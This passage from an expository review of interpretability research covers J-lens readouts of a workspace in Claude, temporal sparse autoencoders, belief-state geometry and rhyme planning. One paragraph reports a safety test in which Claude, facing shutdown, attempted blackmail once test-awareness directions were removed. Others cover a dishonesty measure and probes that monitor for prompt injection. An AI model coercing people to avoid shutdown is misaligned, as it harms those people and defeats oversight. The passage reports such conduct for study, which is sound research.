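To estimate how many J-lens vectors are active, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt each activation from these vectors, adding more until another vector helped no more than a random direction would. In the band of middle layers, the median was about 25 active vectors. Beyond what random directions could explain, these vectors never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations.

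Much of what the middle layers hold besides these shared concepts seems to be routine detail about the text. Gurnee and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and checked which of its features line up with a few J-lens vectors. At most about 15 percent did, excluding features that simply produce the next token. The features that didn't line up included ones for the first digit of a page range and for section headers in academic papers.

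Directions that account for little of an activation's variance can still have a large effect on the output. Ostrow and colleagues proved that the directions the lens selects can account for almost none of the variance or almost all of it, because the lens measures how a direction affects the output, not how much activations vary along it.

One idea can activate many J-lens vectors at once, so the 25 directions also aren't 25 separate ideas. After Claude had read only the word "shark" in a list, the lens showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean".

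Gurnee and colleagues studied this with lists of 80 words. They counted a word as present if the lens ranked it among the top 25 tokens at any layer in the band. When the words were unrelated, about six of those read so far were present at a time, with only one or two at any single layer, and older ones dropped out. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 were present after Claude had read the first few. Since Claude can't have been storing words it hadn't read, it had probably represented the category, which the lens displayed as many of its members.

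A rough calculation shows how much this matters for capacity. Claude's vocabulary size isn't public, but with Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a free choice of 25 tokens would convey about 340 bits. Six unrelated words convey about 92 bits, and two convey about 33. These figures leave out the strength of each direction and any concept the lens can't name. But the separate words the lens shows at one layer carry little more information than one or two tokens of text.

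Dehaene and Naccache first objected that 25 concepts is far more than the three or four items people can hold in working memory. After the list experiments, they described the J-space as holding a small number of coherent ideas.

### Holding a thought while writing something else

Claude can also keep a concept active that is unrelated to the words it is producing. When Gurnee and colleagues told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting, "orange" was the lens's top token at several layers. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared first and "seven" appeared in higher layers. Mentioning a concept in the prompt was often enough to activate it, so telling Claude to concentrate added less than one might expect.

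The researchers then gave Claude two things to think about at once. Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, appeared at the same positions about as often as chance would predict, but a concept and a calculation rarely did. At positions where either the concept or the calculation was among the lens's top ten tokens, the other was too only 9 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent by chance. When Claude had to hold a concept as well, the answer to the calculation reached the lens's top five tokens in 72 percent of trials, down from 95 percent. The limit therefore seems to depend on what the model is doing with the content as well as on the number of concepts.

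### Swapping one concept for another

The strongest evidence that the model uses these directions comes from experiments that swap them. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly an activation contained each of two J-lens vectors, then exchanged the two strengths and left everything at right angles to both vectors unchanged. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", Claude said that the animal that spins webs has 6 legs. Across 50 two-step questions, 70 percent of randomly chosen swaps made the answer that matched the new concept Claude's first choice, compared with 54 percent in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

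A single swap can change Claude's answers to different kinds of question. After the researchers replaced "France" with "China", Claude gave China's capital, language and continent. Such swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with number words. Across all four categories tested, they worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Claude may process small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match their J-lens vectors.

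The swaps don't rule out a concept having effects outside the J-space, so Gurnee and colleagues also built a direction for each concept without using the lens and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. In one test, Claude had to think of an item from a category and name it. The J-space part contained 6 to 7 percent of the direction's variance, but swapping it brought the new item into Claude's top five answers 59 percent of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 5 percent of the time, and never when the researchers kept the J-space strengths fixed.

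This test scaled both parts to the same size, which made the J-space part about four times as strong relative to the remainder as it normally is. The comparison therefore shows each part's effect relative to its size, but exaggerates the J-space's share of the total effect. The result with fixed strengths is more convincing because it suggests that the remainder affects the answer only by changing the J-space.

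### Using the same information with and without the J-space

Information can guide the model's output without going through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude's answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" in both cases, so reading a concept with the lens doesn't prove that the task depends on it.

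An experiment with line lengths had a similar result. Claude can continue a text and break its lines at about the right width, which requires some count of the characters. The lens showed no numbers while Claude did this. When the researchers asked Claude how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping them changed the answer.

The J-space can also do different jobs at different layers. In one experiment, a sentence hinted at a country, such as France, and Claude had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction in the upper part of the band made Claude less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing it in the lower part had little effect when Claude was asked to name France, but made Claude say "France" about five times as often when it was supposed to name a different country. The lower layers seem to use the concept to suppress the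 word, while the upper layers seem to use it to produce the word.

### What fails when the J-space is removed

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position over a range of layers. They left in place any direction whose token was among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the model could still produce its next word. Even the widest range of layers had little effect on some tasks, while others fell well below the level of the smaller Haiku 4.5:

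| Little affected | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Trivia questions without answer choices |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Summarising a text |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing an analogy |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translating |
| Classifying sentiment | Two-step questions, simple ciphers and sonnets |

Gurnee and colleagues describe the surviving tasks as automatic and the failing ones as flexible. The two kinds of knowledge question don't fit this division neatly. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things Claude does without the J-space. Yet without it, Claude did much worse on trivia questions where it had to supply the answer itself. The surviving tasks mostly require the model to choose or copy something already in the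 prompt.

Another explanation is that the removal affected words the model would need later. The exception protects likely next tokens, but a J-lens vector can also stand for a word several positions ahead. For example, in a rhyming couplet, the lens showed the planned rhyme "fight" before Claude had written the second line, and swapping it for "light" changed the line's ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". Removing such words could damage translations, summaries and poems even if the model's reasoning were intact.

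Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks need the J-space. They suggest that "automatic" could be defined, for language models, as not needing it. The claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would then be true by definition, so it would no longer explain anything.

Removing the J-space did much less damage to Claude's performance on school maths problems when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer the same problems directly. Once the model has written down an intermediate result, later positions can read it from the text, so the J-space doesn't need to hold it. Writing also lets the model do more computation in sequence, which may have helped too.

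The lens can show the order of such steps even when the model doesn't write them down. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, "21" reached the top of the ranking in Claude Opus 4.5 at about layer 71, "42" about eight layers later, and "49" only in the last layers. Changing each value affected the answer at about the layer where the lens showed it. In Sonnet 4.5, however, swapping the 4 or the 17 in the J-space had almost no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space and place only the result in it.

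### How the layers amplify and copy these concepts

A concept can be useful to many parts of the network only if those parts respond to it. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into each MLP and measured the size of the output. In the band, J-lens vectors produced up to about ten times as much output as random directions. Directions that neurons in the previous layer write to produced about as much as random ones.

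Much of this tenfold gain may follow from how the lens works. It selects directions that have a large effect on the final output, and a direction is more likely to have a large effect if the next MLP amplifies it. Ostrow and colleagues' formula includes this bias in the factor a. Gurnee and colleagues point out that they tested each direction by itself, while in a real activation the MLP's response depends on everything else present.

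Attention heads copy content between positions. To find the heads that specialise in this, the researchers ranked those in the band by how strongly they pass on J-lens vectors without turning one concept into another. They then switched off the top 1 percent, most of which were in the lower half of the band. At the layer with the largest change, 67 percent of the lens's top 25 tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86 percent when they switched off random heads from the same layers. The most likely next token changed at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for random heads.

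These heads mattered much more when Claude had to retrieve a concept from an earlier position. In one test, the researchers added a J-lens vector to the activations for the user's message, then asked Claude whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude named the right concept in 54 percent of trials with all its heads and in 9 percent without these heads.

Dehaene and Naccache consider the lack of feedback loops within a forward pass a key difference from the brain, where such loops keep the contents of the workspace active. They accept that the sequence of layers may partly replace these loops.

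When a new category pushes an earlier one out of the J-space, attention can still retrieve the earlier words from the key-value cache. The limit of a few ideas therefore applies to each position, not to the model's memory of the whole text. But the J-space may help connect distant words. Dehaene and Naccache report a preliminary experiment in which the first word of a sequence determined the last. Removing the J-space made it harder for the model to complete the sequence when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent.

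### What the model recognises without mentioning it

The lens can also show judgments that appear nowhere in the text. In one safety test, Claude acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before Claude had written anything. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these words and others related to testing. Claude then described the situation as a test in 3 percent of its responses, down from 71 percent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, up from none.

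Training affects which judgments enter the J-space, and when. In one prompt, a user mentions having taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. In the finished model, "dangerous" and "WARNING" appeared in the J-space while the model was still processing the message. At the same point in the message, the version that Anthropic had not yet trained to act as an assistant showed only "pain", "now" and "feels". So the J-space existed before that training, but some of its later content is the assistant's reaction to the text it processes.

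Gurnee and colleagues also deliberately changed the contents of the J-space. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted it during a task, then tested it without interruptions. On a test of whether it would admit that a bug report was made up, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the score back to 0.22, so most of the improvement depended on those directions. On a second honesty test, removing such directions reversed only part of the gain.

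### Concepts that take more than one token

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can't show the full name of a concept when that name is split into several tokens. "Blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to one another. A reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" in its output can't tell whether the model has connected the number to the spider. Both limits make the estimate of 25 active directions less reliable as a measure of the concepts the model is representing.

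To cover longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write passages that naturally lead up to it and averaged the activations just before the word would appear. They then subtracted the average over all words and corrected for the directions in which activations vary most. The template lens found intermediate concepts about equally well whether they were one token long or four, while the J-lens did much worse on the longer ones. Swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed Claude's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer too early and misses the steps before it.

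An "oracle lens" produces short phrases rather than single tokens. It uses a second model trained to find phrases whose directions together reconstruct the activation. In the blackmail test, it gave "expose his affair and" where the J-lens gave only "black". In Haiku 4.5, ten four-token phrases explained 31 percent of the variance in activations that had been rescaled to vary equally in all directions. Because of the rescaling, this figure isn't directly comparable with the 10 percent limit for the J-lens, but it suggests that single tokens miss some of the content that the model could put into words.

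## How one vector carries content that changes at different speeds

When Claude read lists of words, the category stayed near the top of the J-lens ranking throughout a 20-word block, while the word being read changed at every step. The vector at each position has to hold both the category and the current word, along with any content that lasts for pages.

### Measuring a timescale

Researchers measure how long content lasts by its autocorrelation, which is its correlation with itself a certain number of tokens later. That number of tokens is the lag, τ. For a feature with strength f(t) at position t,

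ρ(τ) = correlation between f(t) and f(t + τ)

The feature's timescale is roughly the range of lags over which ρ stays well above zero.

A page about lighthouses might include the sentences "The keeper climbs the tower every night. The lamp needs fresh oil." The part of speech changes at almost every word, the grammatical subject changes from the keeper to the lamp at the sentence boundary, and the topic stays the same for the whole page. Suppose every sentence has 20 tokens and every page has 500, and each property takes a new, unrelated value whenever it changes. If a property lasts for B tokens, its autocorrelation ρ(τ) equals the probability that two positions τ tokens apart fall within the same stretch, which is 1 − τ/B up to lag B and zero beyond it.

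| Content | Lasts for | Lag 1 | Lag 10 | Lag 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 1 token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subject | 20 tokens | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Topic | 500 tokens | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Whole vector | | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

The last row gives the autocorrelation of the whole vector, assuming that the three properties lie along perpendicular directions and make up 50, 30 and 20 percent of its variance. It is then the average of the rows above, weighted by those percentages.

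Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measure this last row in real models. They subtract the mean from the activations, scale them to an average squared length of one, and take the average dot product between positions τ apart. Content contributes to this average only if it has the same direction at both positions. Different sets of features can produce the same curve, so the result doesn't show which features are responsible.

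### How a transformer keeps slow content

A recurrent network passes a state from each word to the next, so old content can stay in that state. A transformer has no such state, so attention has to retrieve the page's topic from earlier positions and add it to the vector that holds each new word.

In GPT-2 Small, for example, six heads in the first layer attend to earlier tokens with weights that decay exponentially over about 50 tokens, according to *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*. Together they produce something close to an unordered list of those tokens. The list changes little from one position to the next because most of its tokens stay the same, but the heads recompute it at each position.

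Higher layers can retrieve conclusions as well as words. But passing a conclusion from each position to the next would use a layer per step, so the model would run out of layers before the end of a page. Later positions have to attend directly to a position where the conclusion is available, or recompute it.

### What repetition buys

Repeating slow content makes it easier to read. Suppose k = 400 features are active in a vector of width d = 4,096. By the estimate √(k/d), the interference in reading one of them is typically about 0.31, compared with a signal of 1. If the interference is normally distributed, using a threshold of 1/2 to decide whether a feature is active gives the wrong answer about 5 percent of the time.

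Now suppose that the topic feature is active at 16 positions and an attention head gives them equal weight. The signal still averages 1, but the interference differs in sign from position to position and partly cancels:

0.31 / √16 ≈ 0.08

The threshold is now more than six times the typical interference, so errors practically disappear. Unequal weights reduce the benefit. If the weights w sum to one, the average is only as good as an equal average over 1/Σw² positions. A head that puts half its weight on one of the 16 positions and spreads the rest evenly does only as well as an equal average over fewer than four.

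The calculation also assumes that the interference is independent from one position to the next. That is plausible for interference from fast features, but slow features interfere with one another in the same way at many positions in a row. If the interference at any two positions has a correlation of r, averaging T positions reduces its size from σ to

σ × √(r + (1 − r)/T)

With r = 1/4, averaging 16 positions reduces the error only from 0.31 to 0.17, and averaging more can't bring it below 0.16. Copying causes a similar problem. If 15 positions copied their estimate of the topic from the first, they also copied its errors, so averaging all 16 is no more accurate than reading one.

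Repetition also takes up room. A choice among 1,000 topics conveys about 10 bits, but if every position in a 500-token page repeats it, the activations store those 10 bits 500 times. The slow features interfere with the other features at each position. In the earlier example with a million possible features, a layer could reliably read about 37 active ones, so if ten of them described topic and style, only 27 would remain for everything else.

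In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that a weighted sum of the previous 500 activations could account for up to 80 percent of an activation's variance. Some of this is automatic, because 500 random directions would capture about 22 percent of a random vector with 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma-2-2B. The figure still suggests a great deal of overlap between positions, but it doesn't mean that 80 percent of each vector is unchanged content, because a weighted sum can also combine old content in new ways.

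### What sparse autoencoders assume about time

A standard SAE ignores this overlap because it encodes every position separately. During training, it minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty R on the active features z. Lubana and colleagues point out that this is the same as looking for the most probable features under the assumption

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ e^(−λR(z₁)) × … × e^(−λR(z_T))

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the formula is a product, it treats the features at one position as independent of those at the next. It also assumes that the number of active features follows the same distribution everywhere. Lubana and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of activations rises steadily as a text goes on, so later positions probably need more features.

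SAE features can persist despite this assumption. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained two standard kinds of SAE on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. After a feature had been active, later activations stayed aligned with its direction for a while. This alignment faded more slowly in ordinary documents than in texts made of sentences from different documents, so it depended on more than local grammar. Feature activations from earlier tokens also helped to reconstruct later activations, but only within the same document. Standard SAEs don't make use of this persistence.

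Lubana and colleagues proposed a method that does, called Temporal Feature Analysis. It uses attention over earlier positions to predict part of each activation, and a sparse code for what is new. To test it on Gemma-2-2B, they split the activations into a slow and a fast part by frequency, with equal energy in each, and measured how similar each method's features were to the two parts on a scale from 0 to 1:

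| Features | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Predictable component | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New component | 0.19 | 0.75 |

In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable component was much more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events. Standard SAEs mostly grouped tokens by the word itself.

### Temporal and Persistent SAEs

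Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training objective instead. They reserve 20 percent of the SAE's features for high-level content and add a loss that makes these features similar at adjacent tokens:

−log( e^(s(z_t, z_(t−1))) / Σ_j e^(s(z_t, z_(t−1)^(j))) )

Here, z_t contains the high-level features at position t, s is cosine similarity, and the sum runs over all the texts j in a training batch. A feature that was always active would be perfectly smooth, but it would also make different texts look alike, which the loss penalises. The full loss also includes the reconstruction error and a mirrored version of this term.

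Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Probes identified an exam question's subject, and which question a token came from, much better with these SAEs than with standard ones. They identified part of speech about equally well with both. These SAEs also reconstructed activations about as well as standard ones. When the researchers joined unrelated passages, most of the strongest features changed at the boundaries, though some stayed active into the next passage.

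Which tokens are compared affects what the SAE finds. When Bhalla and colleagues used a random recent token instead of the previous one, accuracy at identifying which question a token came from rose by 11 percentage points, and accuracy at identifying its part of speech fell by 10.

Persistent SAEs, by Luo and colleagues, don't fix the slow features in advance. Each feature j has a state h that combines its previous value with the new activation a:

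h_j(t) = λ_j × h_j(t − 1) + (1 − λ_j) × a_j(t)

The SAE reconstructs the model's activation from these states and learns λ_j for every feature. If a feature isn't activated again, its state loses half its strength in about 7 tokens when λ = 0.9 and about 69 when λ = 0.99. The training sequences were 256 tokens long, so they provide little evidence about much longer timescales.

Most features turned out to be fast, with a small group of very slow ones. Luo and colleagues call the top 1 percent slow and the bottom half fast. They compared the two kinds of SAE on Gemma-2-2B:

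| | Temporal SAE | Persistent SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Slow features | 20 percent, fixed in advance | Learned |
| Training rewards | Reconstruction and similarity between neighbours | Reconstruction |
| Change between tokens, slow / fast | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.03 / 0.18 |
| Interpretability score, slow / fast | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.79 / 0.89 |

Features with high λ activated unusually often at punctuation and conjunctions, and those with low λ at nouns. Luo and colleagues, citing other studies, suggest this may be because models gather information about a passage at punctuation and conjunctions. The states of the slow features mostly tracked broad subjects. In a text that switched between exam subjects, a probe that used the slowest features identified the current subject almost as well as one whose features had been chosen using the subject labels.

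Luo and colleagues also tested whether a model could monitor another AI system for prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails. They trained a probe to detect an injection at the end of the suspicious text. Fast features worked best at that point, but slow features kept a clearer signal up to 350 tokens later.

### What these methods can prove

A method that rewards slowly changing features will find them if the activations contain any, so the smoothness of Temporal SAE features is not evidence that the model itself separates slow from fast content. The probe results are more informative, because the training included no subject labels. But the topic of a text changes slowly, so a search for slow directions would find topics in any model that represents them, however it organises them.

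Persistent SAEs are better evidence because a feature gets a high λ only if its past activations help with reconstruction. Luo and colleagues confirmed that the model's own activations stayed aligned longer with features with higher λ, whereas the two groups in the Temporal SAE didn't differ clearly in how long this alignment lasted. The learned λ values also form a continuous range, which fits a spectrum of timescales better than two kinds of content.

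However, the state h exists only in the SAE. With λ = 0.99, it reduces noise as much as an equal average over about 199 positions, so a topic can be easier to read from h than from any single activation. This could explain why the slow states separated exam subjects more clearly than the model's activations did. A signal 350 tokens after an injection may also come partly from the SAE's memory. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that context the model still carries may also reactivate the same slow features.

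Interventions can show whether the model uses these directions. When Luo and colleagues pushed the monitoring model's activations along directions built from slow features, its judgement about whether an injection had occurred changed more than when they used directions from fast features or standard SAEs, so the slow directions do affect this judgement. To test whether the model is organised by timescale, researchers could remove slow directions and check whether long-range predictions get worse while local grammar stays intact, then remove fast directions and check for the opposite pattern.

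### Beliefs about the source of a text

Slow content can also be a belief that the model updates as it reads. For example, suppose a program writes 0, then 1, then a random bit, over and over. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point and sees a 1 should assign a probability of 2/3 that it is the fixed 1 and 1/3 that it is the random bit. If the next symbol is also a 1, the first must have been the fixed one, because a 0 always follows the random bit. From then on, the reader knows the program's place in the cycle.

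In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers represent such beliefs. They trained a four-layer model of width 64 on text from a process with three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief about the three states is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs for this process form a fractal. A linear map from the final activations to the correct beliefs reproduced the fractal closely. When they shuffled which input belonged to which belief, the map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle.

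The model therefore represents its beliefs, the probabilities of the hidden states, in a linearly readable form. In some processes, different beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next token but to different predictions later. In experiments with such processes, Shai and colleagues found the beliefs spread across earlier layers instead of in the last one, probably because the last layer's output is used only to predict the next token. They didn't test whether the model updates its beliefs by the rule the theory describes, and all their examples were small.

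Cagnetta and Acevedo use this idea to explain persistence. If a hidden variable controls a stretch of text, the model's estimate of that variable can stay fixed until the stretch ends.

A model may also keep information that is no longer useful. In a follow-up experiment with small transformers, a random "coin" affected the text for a while and then stopped mattering. The models still represented the coin's value long afterwards, although removing it no longer changed their accuracy. When there was only one coin, narrowing the residual stream didn't make the models drop it, probably because attention could recompute its value from the text. When many old coins competed for space, narrower models dropped some, starting with the oldest. If large models behave similarly, a feature's persistence is poor evidence that the model still needs it.

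### Whether timescales lengthen with depth

In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) found that higher layers of the recurrent language models they studied retained context for longer. They gave each network the same passage from *Anna Karenina* after either its real context or a random one, and measured how quickly the difference in activations disappeared. In the top layer of a two-layer network, about 70 percent of units had a timescale under 3 words and 13 percent had one above 7. The earlier context had little effect on most units if it ended with a full stop.

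Such a hierarchy can form without slower components in the higher layers. Sarkar and Howard (2026), in *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization*, built a network with the same range of memory timescales in every layer and trained it to classify sequences in an artificial language with letters, words and sentences. The length of context that affected a layer still grew exponentially with depth, because each layer combined the units that the layer below had detected.

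Transformers show a similar change across layers. In *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023) swapped words and measured the effect on later activations. A word's influence faded exponentially with distance in early layers but followed a power law in later ones. Under a power law, each doubling of the distance reduces the influence by the same factor, so words keep some effect over much longer distances. The span of text that influences later layers also depends more on the text's structure than on a fixed number of tokens.

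Cagnetta and Acevedo tested a possible reason in a five-layer transformer. Their artificial texts of 32 tokens come from a tree of symbols like the one Doshi and colleagues used, so the hidden symbols cover 2, 4, 8 or more tokens. Higher layers represented symbols that cover more tokens. In layer 4, the autocorrelation dropped at lags of 2, 4 and 8 tokens, which match the lengths these symbols cover. Each drop appeared during training when the model learned the corresponding level of the tree. These results come from one grammar and one training run.

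Cagnetta and Acevedo then studied five language models with 160 million to 9 billion weights. The median number of consecutive tokens for which an SAE feature stayed active rose with depth, then levelled off or fell slightly in the last quarter of the network. Most of the growth with depth disappeared when they shuffled the positions, which leaves each feature's frequency unchanged. This suggests that most of the growth isn't explained by features in higher layers being active more often.

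The total autocorrelation also rose with depth, but part of it came from the average activation of each text. After Cagnetta and Acevedo subtracted that average, the total stayed roughly level in the second half of the network. This result fits better with J-lens readouts, which are most persistent in the middle layers.

Removing one persistent SAE feature reduced the autocorrelation by 3 to 13 percent during the feature's longest runs. Removing an active feature that didn't persist reduced it by less than 1 percent. Cagnetta and Acevedo subtracted the features from recorded activations without running the later layers again, so the result confirms which directions the two activations share but gives little evidence about what the model does with them.

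### Comparisons with the brain

Human brains also seem to process language over a range of timescales. Sarkar and Howard describe experiments in which people heard stories with the words, sentences or paragraphs in scrambled order. Early auditory areas responded reliably to individual words in any order, while some parietal and frontal areas responded reliably only when longer stretches of the story were intact.

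Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, compared the layers of GPT-2 XL with electrode recordings from nine epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. Using only words that GPT-2 XL had predicted correctly, they found when each layer's activations best predicted brain activity, relative to the start of the word. Higher layers matched later activity, with a correlation of 0.85 between layer number and time in a region that includes Broca's area, but an area near the early auditory cortex showed no clear order. Artificial layers that blended the first and last ones in varying proportions gave a weaker effect, so a gradual shift from one to the other couldn't explain the whole result.

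These times measure the order of processing, not how long content lasts. The largest spread between layers was a little over 500 milliseconds. The podcast has about 5,000 words, or one every 360 milliseconds on average, so the whole sequence takes about as long as one and a half words. The timing is evidence that the brain and the model go through similar steps in a similar order, but it can't show that higher layers keep a topic for a page.

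Even this order depends on the model and its input. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 models with magnetic recordings of brain activity from three people who each listened to 10 hours of audiobooks. In the Pythia family, the correlation between layer depth and the timing of the brain response rose from 0.44 (not statistically significant) in the smallest model to 0.96 in the largest. In a 3-billion-weight Llama model, it rose from 0.19 without context to 0.93 with 1,000 words of context, and most of the gain came within the first 50 words.

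The match between layers and brain regions is less consistent. Yang and colleagues found that later layers didn't reliably correspond to higher-level areas. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that the layer that best predicts brain activity is relatively earlier in larger models. A layer's relative depth is therefore an unreliable guide to which part of the brain's processing it resembles.

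## How activations carry constraints on text not yet written

Some slow content restricts what a model can write later. The first line of a couplet sets the rhyme for the second. A fixed line width limits how many words fit before a break, a request for a table determines the format of the answer, and the subject of the next paragraph may already be clear from the prompt. These constraints are long-range because earlier text determines them well before the model has to act on them.

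To show that activations hold such a constraint, researchers need to decode it before the model writes the text it constrains. They also have to rule out simpler cues. After a line ending "had to grab it", a probe that detects only "grab it" could guess "rabbit", even if the model had not yet worked out any rhyme. Finally, they need to show that changing the activation changes the later text in the expected way. This is the strongest evidence, though changing the activation at "grab it" itself may do little more than replace a word the model has read.

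### Computing ahead or leaving useful traces

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why current activations might help with later text. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will be useful at later positions, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to be useful at later positions too. For example, a topic feature helps predict both the next word and words much further on.

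Pre-caching can develop because errors at later positions also affect how training adjusts the computation at earlier ones. Let θ_i be the weights as the model uses them at position i, and ℓ_j the loss at position j. The training signal is then

Σ_i Σ_(j ≥ i) ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i

Wu and colleagues also trained models "myopically", keeping only the terms with j = i. Later positions in a myopic model can still use earlier activations, but errors at those positions no longer influence how the model learns to compute the earlier activations. The difference in loss between a myopic and a normal model measures how much pre-caching helps.

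They first built a task that requires it. Each position receives a random number x. Usually the model only has to return x, but with probability p it has to return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. A two-layer model can do this easily if every position computes its own sine in the first layer and the second layer adds them up. Normal models learned this, even at p = 0.01, when about 90 percent of the sines are never needed. Their loss, divided by p, was below 0.1 at every p tested. On the same measure, myopic models had losses between 0.97 and 1.26, and always answering zero gives 1.26.

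The result was different on ordinary text, where a model with the GPT-2 architecture had a loss of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training. A model that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model got about 94 percent of the benefit of earlier text without any pre-caching. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights, which Wu and colleagues fine-tuned from existing versions instead of training from scratch.

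These averages could easily miss planning that matters only occasionally. If one token in 10,000 is a rhyme word, and planning lowers its loss by 3, the average loss falls by only 0.0003. The training texts were also 64 tokens long, which left little room for long-range constraints.

### How far ahead probes can see

*Future Lens* (Pal et al., 2023) was an early attempt to read later tokens from a single activation. According to the summary in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts et al., 2025), a linear map could predict a model's output up to four tokens ahead, but only from some layers.

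Such predictions don't require pre-caching. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examined linear maps that predict up to five tokens ahead in Gemma 2. At every distance, the maps relied less on features that pre-caching seemed to have produced than on features that directly help with the next token. This suggests that probes predict the next few words mostly from breadcrumbs. Pre-caching could still be common, because a pre-cached result need not predict any particular word. One of the stored sines, for instance, is useful only once the model adds it to nine others.

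Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested longer distances. They let three models continue passages of ordinary text and trained linear probes on every layer to predict the words the models would write. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies.

The result may partly reflect how large the probes were relative to their training data. For Gemma-3-27B, a probe that scores every token in the vocabulary has about 1.4 billion weights, and the training data contained only around 100,000 positions. A probe trained on more data might find something, but there is reason to expect little, because the eighth word depends on the seven before it, and the model normally runs a full pass through its layers to choose each one. A single activation can't contain the result of eight passes unless the model has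 learned a shortcut.

A rhyme is such a shortcut because it restricts a later word whatever comes in between. In couplets, where the rhyme word was also about eight tokens away on average, Ma and Rui found that probes at the newline did far better than the probes on ordinary text.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known evidence that models plan rhymes comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) describe in *What's the Plan?*. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote a second line that ended in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline between the lines. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme changed too, so the model had been writing towards a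 particular ending.

The researchers could also inject a word that didn't fit, such as "green". *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that the injected word appeared in the line in 70 percent of 25 poems. Injecting it at other positions had no effect. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their tool, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, missed some plans.

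Maar and colleagues looked for the same behavior in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They took the average activation for lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for lines with another, and added the difference to the activation at a single token. When they did this at the last word of the first line, nearly all the models used the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhyme correctly. In one example, adding the difference for "-ight" changed the end of a line from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light".

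To check whether the earlier words in the second line also led towards the rhyme, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, whether the rhyme came from the original text or from the intervention. The intended rhyme therefore affects the words before the last one. But this doesn't show that the model has already chosen "light" rather than "night", because a preference for words that often lead to an "-ight" ending could have the same effect.

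### The last word and the newline

The newline plays a smaller role in most open models. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme there to a marked degree only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui replaced activations with ones from a prompt that had a different rhyme. The table shows how often the second line then took the new rhyme when they replaced all layers at one position:

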